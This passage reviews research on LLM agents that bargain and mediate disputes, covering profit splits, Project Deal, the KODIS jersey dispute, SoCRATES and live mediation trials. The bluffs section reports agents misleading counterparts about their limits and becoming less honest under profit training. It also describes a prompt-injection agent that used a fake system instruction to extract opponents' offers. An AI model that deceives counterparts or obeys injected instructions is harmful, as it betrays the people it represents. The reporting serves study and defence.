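| Mid-tier | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 1.25 | 100% | 0.0% |

Stronger models created more value. They also took longer, because they kept making and rejecting proposals when a weaker model would have settled. Every agent had instructions to refuse a contract that lost money, so the last column counts failures to follow instructions. Nearly all of these failures came from two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two of the nine that don't reason before answering.

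Liang and Xu also gave each side a level of patience, a number *δ* between 0 and 1 that shrinks its profit with every round. If a contract reached in round *t* brings a profit of *π*, its value to that side is

π × δ^(t − 1)

A profit of 1,000 agreed in the third round is worth 810 to an agent with a δ of 0.9 but only 160 to one with a δ of 0.4, so an impatient agent has a strong reason to accept a poor offer early. Buyers got 70.9% of the profit when their δ was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 40.2% when Liang and Xu swapped the values. The equilibrium shares are about 91% and 13%, so the models exploited impatience much less than theory predicts and stayed closer to an even split.

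In Liang and Xu's study, patience, model tier, the type of demand and who made the first offer together explained only about 15% of the variation in how agents divided the profit. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation, or roughly 14% of the total.

How the profit was split depended partly on which company had made the model. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers averaged 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. With Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, the buyer got 91%. Two copies of the same model can therefore split the profit very unevenly, and which copy gets more depends on which one is selling.

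Patience differs from these other influences because the person who writes the prompt can change the number in an agent's instructions without changing the company's real cost of waiting. For sellers whose true patience was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more on average when their prompt gave it as 0.9. The other agent received the same number and treated it as true, so it couldn't challenge the exaggeration. Outside an experiment, parties don't usually have a reliable figure for each other's patience, and Liang and Xu didn't test what happens when they have to guess.

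### A market in the office

Most of these experiments use goods that nobody owns, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with real owners. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Its LLM Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agent to behave. The agents then spent a week posting listings and bargaining on the company's Slack without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

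Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, represented everyone in two of the runs. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Only the deals from one all-Opus run were real, so none of them involved a weaker agent. The evidence on inequality comes from comparing the runs.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. People also completed about two more deals when Opus represented them. In the most striking case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it for $38 with the same seller and buyer.

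The employees didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents at 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. This is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks, because with so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The employees also didn't know which run was real and were judging lists of things they might never receive, so they may have had less reason to compare prices than someone who had actually sold a bike for $38.

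Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices or the chance of a sale. Liang and Xu's patience setting shifted a lot of profit, but it was part of the formula for what the agent earned, whereas the instructions to be aggressive mostly affected tone. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect, since it sampled 69 colleagues, some of whom wanted to seem nice to their co-workers.

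Liang and Xu's results also limit how far Project Deal's price gap generalises. Among OpenAI's models they found the same pattern as Anthropic, with GPT-5.2 getting more than GPT-5-mini whether it bought or sold. But Qwen3-Max, also a flagship, kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to OpenAI's and Google's flagships, even though it was good at working out the right quantity.

### Bad deals and bluffs

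Agents in this research repeatedly give too much away. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, cite earlier evidence that models often accept *dominated* offers, which are worse for them than an available alternative. In their own test, two agents divided two goods, 100 units of each. One agent valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other agent had the reverse values. The joint value is 400 if each agent takes all of its preferred good, and 300, or 75% of the maximum, if they split both goods evenly.

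Two small Llama models, given only the general goal of finding an acceptable division, averaged 75% and 76% when they reached a deal. A formal protocol for making offers raised the larger model's average to about 83% but barely helped the smaller one. These are weak models by late 2026 standards, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best agents can do. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that training a model to be agreeable could make it concede too early, but they didn't test this explanation.

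Larger models have a related weakness. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate the purchase of a car with ten terms, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. Some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. A seller who knows that the buyer badly wants an extended warranty should offer it in return for a higher price. Sellers with the list recognised the buyer's priorities early in their reasoning, but they often granted what the buyer wanted without asking for enough in return. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's results improved and the seller's got worse.

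To see where this went wrong, Cosentino and colleagues measured how far each changed offer moved towards what the agent thought the other side wanted, and how far it moved towards the agent's own top priorities. A trade-off should do both, but the agents often conceded without moving towards their own priorities. The final deals also depended more on the first price mentioned than on what the two sides valued. Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to write down, before every offer, what they would give and what they would ask for. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient.

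This is a problem for anyone who wants an agent to represent them, but less of one for mediation. A mediator can meet each side separately and then propose the warranty and the higher price together, so neither side has to concede first. Cosentino and colleagues didn't test a mediator, though, and one that relied on the first price, as their agents did, would favour whichever party spoke first.

Conceding readily can work as well as asking for more. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises a comparison in which groups of LLMs made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while groups of people asked for more and had more proposals refused. Both kinds of group gained about the same in total.

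In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 tried 13 times to accept an offer that would have lost it money, even though it had access to its own costs or values. Software safeguards blocked every attempt. None occurred when both sides had full information, so uncertainty about the other party seems to have led the model to misjudge its own position. Liang and Xu's flagship models made no loss-making deals with copies of themselves, but three of their 1,440 deals with other companies' flagships lost one side money. Even with flagship models, a program should therefore check each deal for losses before either side signs.

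*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studied whether agents lie. A buyer and a seller bargained over groceries such as rice or soap, and each had a limit beyond which it would lose money. In some trials, one agent knew both limits, while the other knew its own and only a range for its opponent's. In one exchange, a seller who could have accepted $1.29 asked for $1.95, about 50% more, and called it a fair price.

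An LLM judge scored the honesty of agents that knew more than the other side. The scale ran from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being helpful against their own interest, with 2 for keeping quiet without misleading anyone. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, which means they usually misled without lying outright. Human hagglers also bluff about their limits, and the study has no human scores for comparison.

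Despite the bluffing, the agent that knew less took between 58% and 70% of the gain, although game theory predicts that the better-informed side should take most of it. The less-informed agent tended to open with an ambitious price, and the informed agent moved towards it. Cosentino and colleagues' informed sellers also lost ground, in a different task and with different models, so the result is probably not limited to one experiment. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents to maximise profit, the agents became better bargainers and less honest. Training both sides together left them with less in total than the untrained agents had earned.

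Some developers want agents to deceive. ANAC's Automated Negotiation League, a long-running contest for negotiating software, plans to reward entrants in 2027 partly for how well they mislead their opponents. In the MIT competition, an agent called "Inject+Voss" used *prompt injection*, hiding instructions to another model in an ordinary message. It sent what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from opening to final, and promised that Inject+Voss wouldn't see the answers. Many counterparts complied, and it became one of the best agents at claiming value. A person would probably have found the request odd. An AI mediator that has met both parties in private would hold the information such an attack is designed to extract, so it would need strong protection before anyone told it their real limit.

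### Haggling over a fixed list

Most of this bargaining is haggling, with some trade-offs. The researchers chose the issues in advance, either a quantity and a payment or ten terms of a car purchase, and an agent could succeed only by choosing good values for them. The agents could not discover, for example, that the buyer didn't need a car. Marta and Joe's points table had the same limit.

Liang and Xu checked how much conversation contributes by rerunning their main experiment without messages, so that agents could exchange only numbers and accept or reject them. Agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the share of possible profit from 95.4% to 92.8%, so talking helped only a little. Removing conversation should do far more damage in a dispute like the one between the sisters and their orange, where the solution depends on someone mentioning the peel.

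These tasks leave out what the negotiation scholar Peter Carnevale calls *superordinate* agreements, in which the parties drop their original interests in favour of new ones that emerge. Marta and Joe would reach one if they heard that their landlord planned to sell the building, forgot about the living room and organised the other tenants to stop the sale. At the Program on Negotiation's 2025 summit, Carnevale reported that GPT-4o could recognise such agreements, and that human judges agreed with its classifications. Recognising such an agreement after the fact is much easier than helping two angry people reach one.

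Project Deal gave agents more room to be inventive, since they could offer anything their owners had mentioned. One offered a free day with its owner's dog, another agent accepted, and the outing took place. But the wish to offer experiences came from the owners, and agents didn't always take the chance to be creative. An agent looking for a bike first suggested its owner's paintings or Halloween decorations as part of the payment. The seller's agent then asked for $75, the buyer's offered $55, and they settled on $65 without mentioning the paintings again in the published exchange.

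### Consent when one agent is stronger

The employees in Project Deal agreed to let Claude bargain for them, but they didn't approve the individual deals. Anthropic says this isn't how people should use such agents in the real world. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. He would surely have refused it if asked. A mediated agreement needs the parties' consent, so an AI agent could bargain in a mediation only if the person it represented approved the final agreement.

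Requiring a person's final signature would have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard, but it probably wouldn't have helped the owner of the bike. A price of $38 for a broken bike looks reasonable to someone who doesn't know that a better agent got $65 from the same buyer. People can consent to a deal without being able to judge how well their agent did. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) warns that people may need to use the best available agent. If better agents cost more, the richer party in a divorce or a tenancy dispute would have an advantage that the other might never notice.

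Giving both sides the same model removes one source of inequality but doesn't guarantee a balanced deal, as Qwen3-Max's 91% for buyers shows. Because agents are cheap to run, a better safeguard would be for a mediator to repeat the negotiation with the agents swapped, or with several different models, and show both parties the range of results before asking for signatures. The bike's owner would then see both $38 and $65. This would work for prices and other terms that a program can compare. It would help Marta and Joe less if their agents had never asked why she studies in the living room, because every run would leave out her reason.

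## Tests on recorded and simulated disputes

None of the bargaining agents in the previous section had a mediator. Testing an LLM in that role is difficult partly because mediation is confidential. *ProMediConv* (2026), a benchmark for legal mediation, notes that privacy rules severely restrict access to real transcripts. Researchers have therefore invented disputes for models to mediate, or used quarrels acted out by paid participants, public arguments on Reddit, and conversations in which other LLMs play the parties.

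### Fifty invented disputes

For *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues wrote 50 short disputes about things like missing parcels, noisy dogs and land. Each dispute had two messages from each party. The mediator had to choose one to three of 13 types of intervention from a guide by Canada's Department of Justice, such as encouraging the parties to exchange information, suggesting a break or proposing a solution, and then write a message that carried them out. Members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4o both did this, and evaluators compared the results without knowing which were the model's.

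The evaluators preferred GPT-4o's choice of intervention in 22 disputes and the human choice in 19, and rated them about the same in 9. Tan and colleagues report that the model did at least as well as the humans in 62% of cases. By the same count, the humans did at least as well as the model in 56%.

GPT-4o had a clearer lead in writing the messages. For this task it had to use the types of intervention that the humans had picked, so only the messages differed. Evaluators preferred its messages in 60% of the disputes and rated them at least as good in 84%. In one dispute, somebody refuses to take another person's picture off social media and mocks them for asking. The human mediator said that keeping the picture up was illegal and that it had to be taken down. GPT-4o suggested replacing it with one that both people found funny. The human's message was in effect a ruling, and evaluators often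 marked the human messages down for this kind of overreach.

None of the annotators or evaluators was a trained mediator or a native speaker of English. The study therefore compares GPT-4o with educated amateurs writing in a second language, and fluent prose may explain some of GPT-4o's lead. Every dispute ended with the mediator's message, so the study could not test whether the owner of the picture would have accepted the idea.

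### The basketball jersey

Much of the later work uses the same dispute. In *KODIS*, Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,061 people from over 75 countries to argue about a basketball jersey in an online chat. The buyer believes they ordered a Kobe Bryant jersey for a sick nephew and received the wrong one. The seller believes the listing never named a player and that all sales were final. Each has also posted a hostile review of the other. They can negotiate over the refund, the two reviews and who, if anyone, should apologise. When no human partner turned up within seven minutes, GPT-4 took the other role.

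Participants decided for themselves what mattered. Each divided 100 points among the issues and could earn up to $3 extra by getting what they had said they wanted. From these points, Hale and colleagues calculated each dispute's integrative potential:

IP = 1 − (b · s) / (|b| |s|)

Here *b* and *s* are the buyer's and seller's lists of points, and the fraction measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The score ranges from 0 for identical priorities to 1 for priorities with nothing in common. If Marta puts 8 points on quiet hours and 2 on guests, while Joe puts 3 on quiet hours and 7 on guests, their score is about 0.39.

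About 18% of the disputes ended in an impasse, compared with 3.5% in a similar collection of deal-making conversations. Buyers generally started out angrier. Sellers mostly didn't respond with anger in the disputes that settled, but in those that failed they did, and the buyers got angrier still. One seller offered to take down the bad review if the buyer would do the same, but added "Take it or leave it!" after several accusations of lying. The buyer replied with an insult, and the talks collapsed. A mediator could have repeated the offer without the ultimatum.

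Participants got angry even though the jersey they were arguing over didn't exist. Hale and colleagues warn, however, that the participants were anonymous strangers doing paid work, all of which could change how people express anger and what effect it has. The corpus also contains only this one scenario.

### When would a model step in?

*AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used these recordings to test whether GPT-4 could tell when a dispute needed a mediator. *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the work, reports that GPT-4 read each of 1,782 conversations between people one exchange at a time and rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10. Its average rating was 5.51 for disputes that ended in an impasse and 3.16 for those that settled. It also gave higher ratings to disputes whose participants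 later reported more frustration.

So GPT-4 can recognise a quarrel that is going badly. This is weaker evidence that it can predict that a quarrel will go badly, because each average includes the last exchanges, when people may already have been threatening to leave.

To test the messages, the researchers had crowd workers step into recorded disputes as novice mediators. They then took 20 disputes in which both GPT-4 and a novice had intervened, and had 106 other people each compare the two interventions in one dispute. Of these raters, 71 thought GPT-4's intervention would be more effective and 35 preferred the novice's. They also gave GPT-4 higher marks for timing. But the sample contained only disputes where both mediators had chosen to intervene, so neither could lose marks for interrupting people who were managing on their own. The raters were also bystanders, and a message that looks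 fair to them may still annoy someone in the dispute.

The same researchers then collected 98 jersey disputes with a human novice mediating live. Disputes settled 81% of the time when the mediator spoke and 77% when the mediator stayed silent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The mediators rated their own performance higher than the parties did.

GPT-4o then went through the transcripts and marked where it would have intervened. Among the half of the disputes where the novice's timing was closest to GPT-4o's, 11% ended in an impasse, against 29% in the other half. This does not establish that GPT-4o has better timing than most novices, because in a calm dispute neither would speak, which counts as perfect agreement, and calm disputes usually settle anyway. A second measure avoids this problem because it covers only disputes where the novice did speak. Impasses were rarer when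 the novice and GPT-4o gave the same kind of reason for intervening, such as a misunderstanding or an unreasonable demand. That is better evidence for GPT-4o's judgment, though some disputes may have problems that are easier both to identify and to fix.

Hale and colleagues say plainly that nobody can be sure how well an LLM mediates until it has worked directly between two human disputants. (*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* has since tried an LLM mediator on live human sellers.)

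### SoCRATES

Recorded disputants can't respond to a mediator, but LLMs playing the parties can. Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, built one of the broadest tests of this kind. They produced its scenarios in three steps:

1. An AI agent searches the web for a real conflict in one of eight areas, including commerce, healthcare, law and international relations.
2. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 turns it into a scenario with invented names, up to four topics with fixed options, and two parties who each have 100 points to divide among the topics.
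3. Two copies of the LLM DeepSeek-V3.2 play the parties three times without a mediator. The scenario stays in the test only if all three attempts end in an impasse.

One of the 40 scenarios is based on the planned closure of Mount Sinai Beth Israel, a hospital in Manhattan. In the fictional version, a hospital operator and a state regulator argue over emergency care, money for neighbouring hospitals, protection for staff, and whether the chief executive should publicly apologise for cutting services early. Each party also has private priorities and a fallback. The mediator sees only the background, the topics and the conversation, and decides at every turn whether to speak.

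Yun and colleagues then changed one feature of a scenario at a time. They made the parties competitive, avoidant or accommodating, added a third party, or made the background five times longer. They also set how emotionally reactive each party was, and gave the parties American, Chinese or Korean cultural profiles. Eight LLMs each mediated all 40 scenarios in all 15 conditions, including the unchanged version, for a total of 4,800 conversations.

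DeepSeek-V3.2 also did the scoring. For each topic, it reads the finished conversation, finds the turns where the topic came up and rates the parties' agreement from 1 to 5. On other turns the last rating stands. The program converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them across topics. If *u* is the final score without a mediator and *m* the final score with one, the mediator's *consensus gain* is

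100 × (m − u) / (1 − u)

A mediator who raises agreement from 0.4 to 0.6 has closed a third of the remaining gap and scores about 33.

| Mediator | Gain, all conditions | Gain, unchanged scenarios | Turns on which it spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4 | 48.4 | 22.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.0 | 46.6 | 22.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.9 | 50.0 | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.7 | 55.8 | 20.8% |
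| Gemma 4 26B | 21.0 | 44.4 | 16.4% |
| Nemotron 3 120B | 20.4 | 35.4 | 14.6% |
| Solar Pro 3 | 19.9 | 24.5 | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 15.7 | 40.3 | 31.1% |

Yun and colleagues emphasise that even the best mediator closed only about a third of the gap. This figure is an average over all conditions, most of which were deliberately difficult. In the unchanged scenarios, Qwen3-235B closed more than half. The researchers also didn't test the strongest models of the time as mediators, using GPT-5.4-mini instead of GPT-5.4, so the results don't show what a leading model could do in June 2026, let alone now.

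The last column is a warning against rewarding a mediator for quick reactions. Solar Pro 3 and Qwen3-30B had the highest scores for reacting promptly when agreement fell, but the lowest overall gains. They also spoke the most and started earliest.

Results also varied by type of dispute. The average gain was 41.3 for commercial disputes and 16.6 for disputes inside an organisation. The jersey dispute in KODIS belongs to the easiest category, so good results on it may not carry over to a dispute between two departments.

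When both parties were emotionally reactive, every mediator did worse. Cultural profiles had smaller effects, though gains fell somewhat as the parties moved further from American norms. But the parties always spoke English, and their culture was represented only by a short statement based on six numerical scores per country, which is a poor substitute for the conflicts in CC-Mediation. Early interventions worked best when parties were competitive or reactive, and later ones worked best when there were three parties or a long history to track.

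The mediators also lost between 13.8 and 66.8 points when the parties were accommodating. Yun and colleagues treat this as a weakness in handling one-sided conflicts, but it could partly come from the formula. Accommodating parties may nearly agree without help, and then small differences in agreement become very large scores. For example, if agreement is 0.90 without a mediator and 0.85 with one, the gain is −50.

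The choice of baseline may also have exaggerated the mediators' benefit in the unchanged scenarios. The description suggests that the attempts used to select each scenario also served as its baseline. Those attempts had all failed, but a new attempt without a mediator might sometimes have gone better by luck.

DeepSeek's scores matched human ratings fairly well. Two graduate students rated 1,844 short exchanges from 144 of the conversations, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with DeepSeek's, where 1 would be a perfect match. An older method that scored every topic on every turn reached only 0.37. The paper calls the students experts, but according to an appendix they weren't professional negotiators and worked under a supervisor with academic training in negotiation and diplomacy. The comparison shows that DeepSeek can measure how far two parties in a transcript agree, but it doesn't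 show that the agreement was fair or that real parties would have reached it.

DeepSeek-V3.2 played the parties, scored the conversations and competed as a mediator, so the test could have favoured it. It came third, so any bias was not enough to put it first. The ranking of the mediators stayed similar when Yun and colleagues used Qwen3-235B as the scorer instead. Qwen3-235B also played the parties in a smaller check with three mediators. The gains changed, but the mediators had trouble under much the same conditions. Simulation is most useful for finding these conditions, because no research team could put thousands of people through the same hospital dispute while changing only their temper or the number of parties.

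### Arguments on Reddit

In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) collected 737 Reddit threads containing *flame wars* (long exchanges of personal attacks) on subjects from parenting to football. They asked twelve LLMs to judge each argument, by identifying unfair claims and the points where it escalated, and to write a message to calm it down.

Three LLMs proposed criteria for judging each thread, a fourth merged them, and three people checked and edited the result. A small LLM, Llama 3 8B, then scored the mediators' work from 1 to 10. The averages ran from 7.81 for Llama 3.2 3B to 8.41 for two of Anthropic's Claude models. Even Qwen3-1.7B, a tiny model, got 8.03, only 0.18 less than GPT-5. Li and colleagues don't compare the judge's scores with human ratings, so there is no way to tell whether the 0.6-point gap between the highest and lowest averages means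 much.

The real Reddit users never saw any of these messages. To estimate how they would have reacted, Li and colleagues had another small LLM write their replies. The paper names this model as Qwen3-4B in one place and Llama 3 8B in another. Li and colleagues report less toxic language and fewer exclamation marks after mediation, but little change in how argumentative the simulated users were. The published table has no separate figures for the original threads, which makes the improvement hard to judge. If it is real, mediation made the exchanges more civil without ending the disagreement, which would still be of some value on Reddit.

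It is more informative to compare the LLMs' messages with mediation messages that people had written for an earlier dataset. The LLMs' messages were much longer and considerably harder to read. They used fewer toxic words and addressed people as "you" less often. The human mediators asked more questions, which is a large part of a mediator's job that a model neglects when it writes a balanced paragraph instead.

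### How simulated disputants differ from people

A simulation is useful for mediation only if its parties behave enough like people. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compares 248 human conversations about the jersey dispute with simulated ones. Pairs of LLMs acted out the same scenario 250 times per model, with personalities and priorities drawn to resemble those of the human participants.

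| Who argued | Disputes where someone walked away | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| People | 13% | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 7.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18% | 8.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53% | 11.6 |

The percentage of disputes that settle under a mediator depends heavily on which model plays the parties. A mediator working with two copies of Claude would have had no impasses to prevent, while one working with Gemini could have looked very effective by resolving a few of the many disputes that would otherwise have failed. SoCRATES reduces this problem by comparing mediators on the same parties, but doesn't remove it, since a mediator might be good at handling DeepSeek in particular.

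The models also expressed more anger than people on average, and their anger varied less from one dispute to the next. Claude expressed the most, yet all its disputes ended in a settlement. Anger seems to mean something different in these simulations, because Claude kept negotiating until it reached a deal when an angry human buyer might have left.

Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, compared what human and simulated parties talked about. People usually began with the facts, such as what the listing had said, and moved on to needs, proposals and concessions. Most of the models opened with proposals and conceded earlier, though Claude was closer to the human pattern. Simulated parties often skip the argument over who is right, and getting people past that argument is much of a mediator's early work.

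Giving the models personalities didn't fix this. Models given more agreeable personalities got worse deals, but no personality trait predicted how good a deal people got. When another party responded aggressively, GPT-4o mini tended to escalate and Claude tended to calm things down, while people did both, depending on the situation.

Evidence from outside disputes is similar. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop, and compared them with 31 LLMs playing the same customers. The LLMs were too cooperative, gave complete information at the start and rarely complained when the customer-service agent made a mistake. On a 100-point index of similarity to people, the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More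 capable models weren't reliably more realistic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) likewise describes a growing body of research that finds role-playing LLMs predictable and cooperative.

Zhou and colleagues also found that LLMs rated the service more favourably than people did. Simulated disputants' reports of feeling heard are therefore poor evidence that people would feel heard.

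Simulated customers are too easy to deal with, while simulated disputants can be too angry, too stubborn or too willing to settle, depending on the model. Researchers therefore can't correct a mediator's score by subtracting a fixed amount. None of these studies tested the same mediators on both people and simulated parties, which would be the most direct way to learn whether the mediators rank the same with both.

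Disclosure is probably the hardest thing to simulate. SoCRATES instructs parties not to state their priorities directly, which prevents them from announcing everything at the start. But a model that hides its priorities because of an instruction doesn't have to trust the mediator before revealing them, whereas Joe would.

Nobody has to carry out a simulated agreement, either. In SoCRATES, the hospital operator never has to find the money it promised, and the regulator never has to check that the new clinic opened. People in a real dispute may regret an agreement within days of signing it, so researchers would have to contact them again weeks later to find out whether the mediation had worked.

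## Experiments with people in dispute

James Hale and Jonathan Gratch, two of the researchers behind the jersey dispute, have since tested an LLM mediator in live arguments. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, from September 2026, 164 people played the seller in an online chat. For 55 of them, an AI mediator followed the conversation and could comment after any message. Another 50 had a human mediator, a crowd worker with no professional training, and 59 had no mediator.

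GPT-4o always played the buyer, which the sellers learned only afterwards. Hale and Gratch used it because they wanted more disputes that needed a mediator, and many human buyers in the original recordings never got angry.

The AI mediator consisted of two OpenAI models. GPT-5-mini read each new message and rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10. If the score was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message. The AI and human mediators had almost the same instructions, which were to let the parties resolve the dispute themselves if possible and to step in over problems such as personal attacks, deadlock or misunderstandings.

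| Mediator | Disputes | Impasses | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 26 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Novice human | 50 | 29 | 58.0% |

With groups this small, chance could easily produce these differences. If an AI mediator really did cut impasses from 54% to 47%, researchers would need roughly 800 disputes in each group to detect the effect reliably. So we can't tell from this experiment whether the AI prevented impasses.

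More than half of the disputes ended without a settlement, compared with about 18% in KODIS. GPT-4o was evidently a much harder buyer to settle with than most people are. This gave the mediators many difficult disputes to work on, but the results only cover people in dispute with GPT-4o, and Hale and Gratch say that disputes between two people still need testing.

The group's earlier study of 98 live disputes, with people in all three roles, had suggested a larger effect. Impasses were much rarer when a novice mediator's timing resembled GPT-4o's. Hale and colleagues also found that disputants in those conversations felt better about the outcome, the fairness of the process and their relationship, although the resemblance explained at most 12% of the variation in any of these ratings. When an LLM mediated, the improvement over having no mediator was seven percentage points at best. The comparison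 is rough because the two studies used different models and different buyers, but it is a reason to be cautious about the earlier correlation.

Neither study found that novice mediators helped. In the earlier one, disputants gave somewhat lower ratings on three of four scales when the mediator had spoken. The differences weren't significant, though, and mediators probably speak most in the worst disputes. So an AI that outperforms these novices may be outperforming mediators who had no effect.

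### Anger before and after

The clearest result in the September experiment concerns emotion. GPT-4.1 scored each message from a seller by dividing one point among anger, fear, sadness, joy, compassion, surprise and a neutral category. Hale and Gratch then compared the seller's scores just before and after each message from the mediator.

Mediators tend to step in when a dispute is at its worst, and people often calm down without help, so negative emotion would probably fall somewhat even if the mediator had no effect. To allow for this, Hale and Gratch had GPT-5-mini mark the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have intervened. Negative emotion (anger, fear and sadness combined) fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after the AI's messages. It didn't change significantly after the human mediators' messages or at the marked points. Joy and compassion rose from 0.09 to 0.14 after the AI's messages,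 but the three groups didn't differ reliably on this measure.

To check GPT-4.1's scores, 255 people rated a sample of 50 messages. Their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.58 for anger and 0.44 for compassion, but only 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear. Fear contributed about as strongly as anger to the difference between the groups, so part of the decline was in scores that the human ratings didn't support. The decline in anger is more credible, though on its own it fell just short of statistical significance.

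People can also write calmer messages without feeling calmer. If a mediator asks the seller whether a partial refund would be acceptable, the seller will probably answer with terms instead of insults. That helps the negotiation, but the seller may be just as angry as before. Many professional mediators wouldn't treat a drop in expressed anger as success anyway. Hale and Gratch cite a survey in which most mediators said they encourage people to express emotion freely, and others in the field see emotion as a way to find out what a person values.

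### Who suggests a trade

The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of the points where it could have spoken, and the human mediators did so at 7%. An LLM did this classification too. The suggestions also differed in quality. One human mediator told the parties that both would have to make some compromises. The AI offered two packages. In one, the buyer would apologise briefly, and the seller would take down the review and give 20% store credit. In the other, the buyer would return the jersey at their own expense for a full refund, and both would post neutral updates to their reviews.

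On the list of issues, a refund could only be full, partial or refused, and a review could only stay up or come down. The AI chose among these options but also added store credit and neutral updates, and it earned no points for adding them.

It is less certain whether this led to better deals. Hale and Gratch calculated the points each side earned, counting an impasse as zero. As integrative potential rose, sellers with an AI mediator did increasingly better than sellers with a human one. The two parties' combined points followed the same pattern but narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), and the pattern was weaker still for buyers alone. The analysis left out disputes without a mediator, so it can't show that the AI created more value than the parties would have found by themselves. Because impasses counted as zero, the scores also combine whether the parties agreed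 with how good their agreement was.

The scenario gave the two sides little to trade in many of the disputes. The buyer put 57 of 100 points on getting a refund, and the sellers put an average of 39 on refusing one, more than on anything else. By the formula from KODIS, the integrative potential of a dispute with a seller who had exactly average priorities would be about 0.08. A mediator could create much more value with a seller who cared mostly about getting the buyer's hostile review removed.

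Both kinds of mediator could see how each side had divided its points, so the comparison was fair, though the novices mostly didn't use this information. But having it removed one of the hardest parts of mediation, because real disputants don't hand over a ranked list of what they want. Hale and Gratch also observe that an AI that proposes terms this often is closer to an evaluative mediator than a facilitative one. A facilitative mediator might have asked the seller why the review was such a problem.

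Sometimes a good trade was not enough to settle a dispute. In one case, a human mediator asked whether the seller would give a refund if the buyer returned the jersey. The seller agreed, and so did the buyer, as long as the seller's review also came down. But the seller also wanted an apology, which the buyer refused to give unless the seller admitted a mistake. The seller then said they didn't negotiate with customers like this, and the talks ended even though the two had already agreed on the refund.

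### Preparing one person for the table

Bergen and Kraus tested learning what a person wants, a step that Hale and Gratch had left out. They also compared their system with professional mediators instead of novices. Their program prepares one party in private for a dispute among three roommates. Mediators often skip this preparation. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% had no substantive conversation with the parties before the first session in civil cases, and 61% had none in family cases.

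In the first study, 20 students talked to the program and 18 to a human mediator, for eight to ten minutes each. They filled in the same questionnaire before and after, answering on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Measure | AI, before and after | Human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the mediator | 2.80 → 3.47* | 3.09 → 3.73* |
| Confidence in a good outcome for everyone | 3.27 → 4.07* | 3.18 → 3.91* |
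| Confidence in negotiating | 3.53 → 3.87 | 2.91 → 3.82* |
| Ready to stay true to own principles | 3.60 → 4.07* | 4.09 → 4.27 |
| Ready to handle frustration | 3.13 → 3.73* | 2.91 → 3.36 |

*Significant change.

The two groups improved by similar amounts on trust and on confidence in the outcome. The differences in the other rows are hard to interpret with so few students, especially as the groups started from different levels. For example, students who saw a human mediator had less room to improve on staying true to their principles because they began at 4.09. Neither conversation made students feel significantly better prepared to understand the other roommates, which is one of the main reasons to hold such a conversation.

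The program was clearly better at estimating what the students wanted. Its final root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 0.61, against 0.95 for the mediators. The program's estimates improved as the conversation went on. It had an easier job in one respect, because one copy of GPT-4o only estimated, while a human mediator has to estimate and talk at the same time. A human mediator could use the program's estimates and still handle the conversation.

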